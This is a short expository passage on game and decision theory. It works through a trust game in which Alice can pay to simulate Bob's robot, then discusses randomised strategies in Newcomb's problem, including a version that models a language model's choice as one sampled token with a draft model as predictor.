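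Randomising can also destroy trust. In a second version of the investment game, Alice and her partner Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 if it defects. She can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot, which reveals its probability of cooperating but not what it will do. Once she has paid, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time, because her expected gain is positive. Bob therefore has a reason to send one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Alice's expected gain from trusting it is only $200, which doesn't cover the cost of the simulation. She foresees this and doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she declines to trust the robot.

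Prediction becomes useful again if Alice can invest on safer terms, with a gain of $10,000 if the robot cooperates and a loss of $25,000 if it defects. She prefers these terms for any robot that cooperates less than about 88% of the time. They are worse for Bob, so he mostly sends a robot just reliable enough to earn full trust. Alice can expect to gain about $6,000 from that robot, and both profit if simulation is cheap enough.

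Nozick added a rule that the being leaves Box 2 empty if it predicts that you will base your choice on a random event. Without this rule, you could take one box with probability 0.51 and both with probability 0.49. A being that knew these probabilities but not the result of the draw would be right most often by predicting one box every time, and even then it would be right only 51% of the time. You would get an average of $1,000,490, more than you could get by always taking one box.

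The being could instead fill Box 2 with a probability equal to its estimate of the agent's chance of taking one box. An agent that could set its own chance in advance would then do best to make it 100%, provided the estimate followed the change closely enough. If the choice rests on a single token and the draft's acceptance rate under sampling is α at that token, the draft's estimate of the probability of taking one box is wrong by at most 1 − α. An agent certain to take one box would find Box 2 full with a probability of at least α, and an agent certain to take both would find it full with a probability of at most 1 − α. The difference is at least 2α − 1, which exceeds 0.001 if α is above 0.5005. But α would have to be that high for both agents, and a published rate normally covers only one version of the draft's target.
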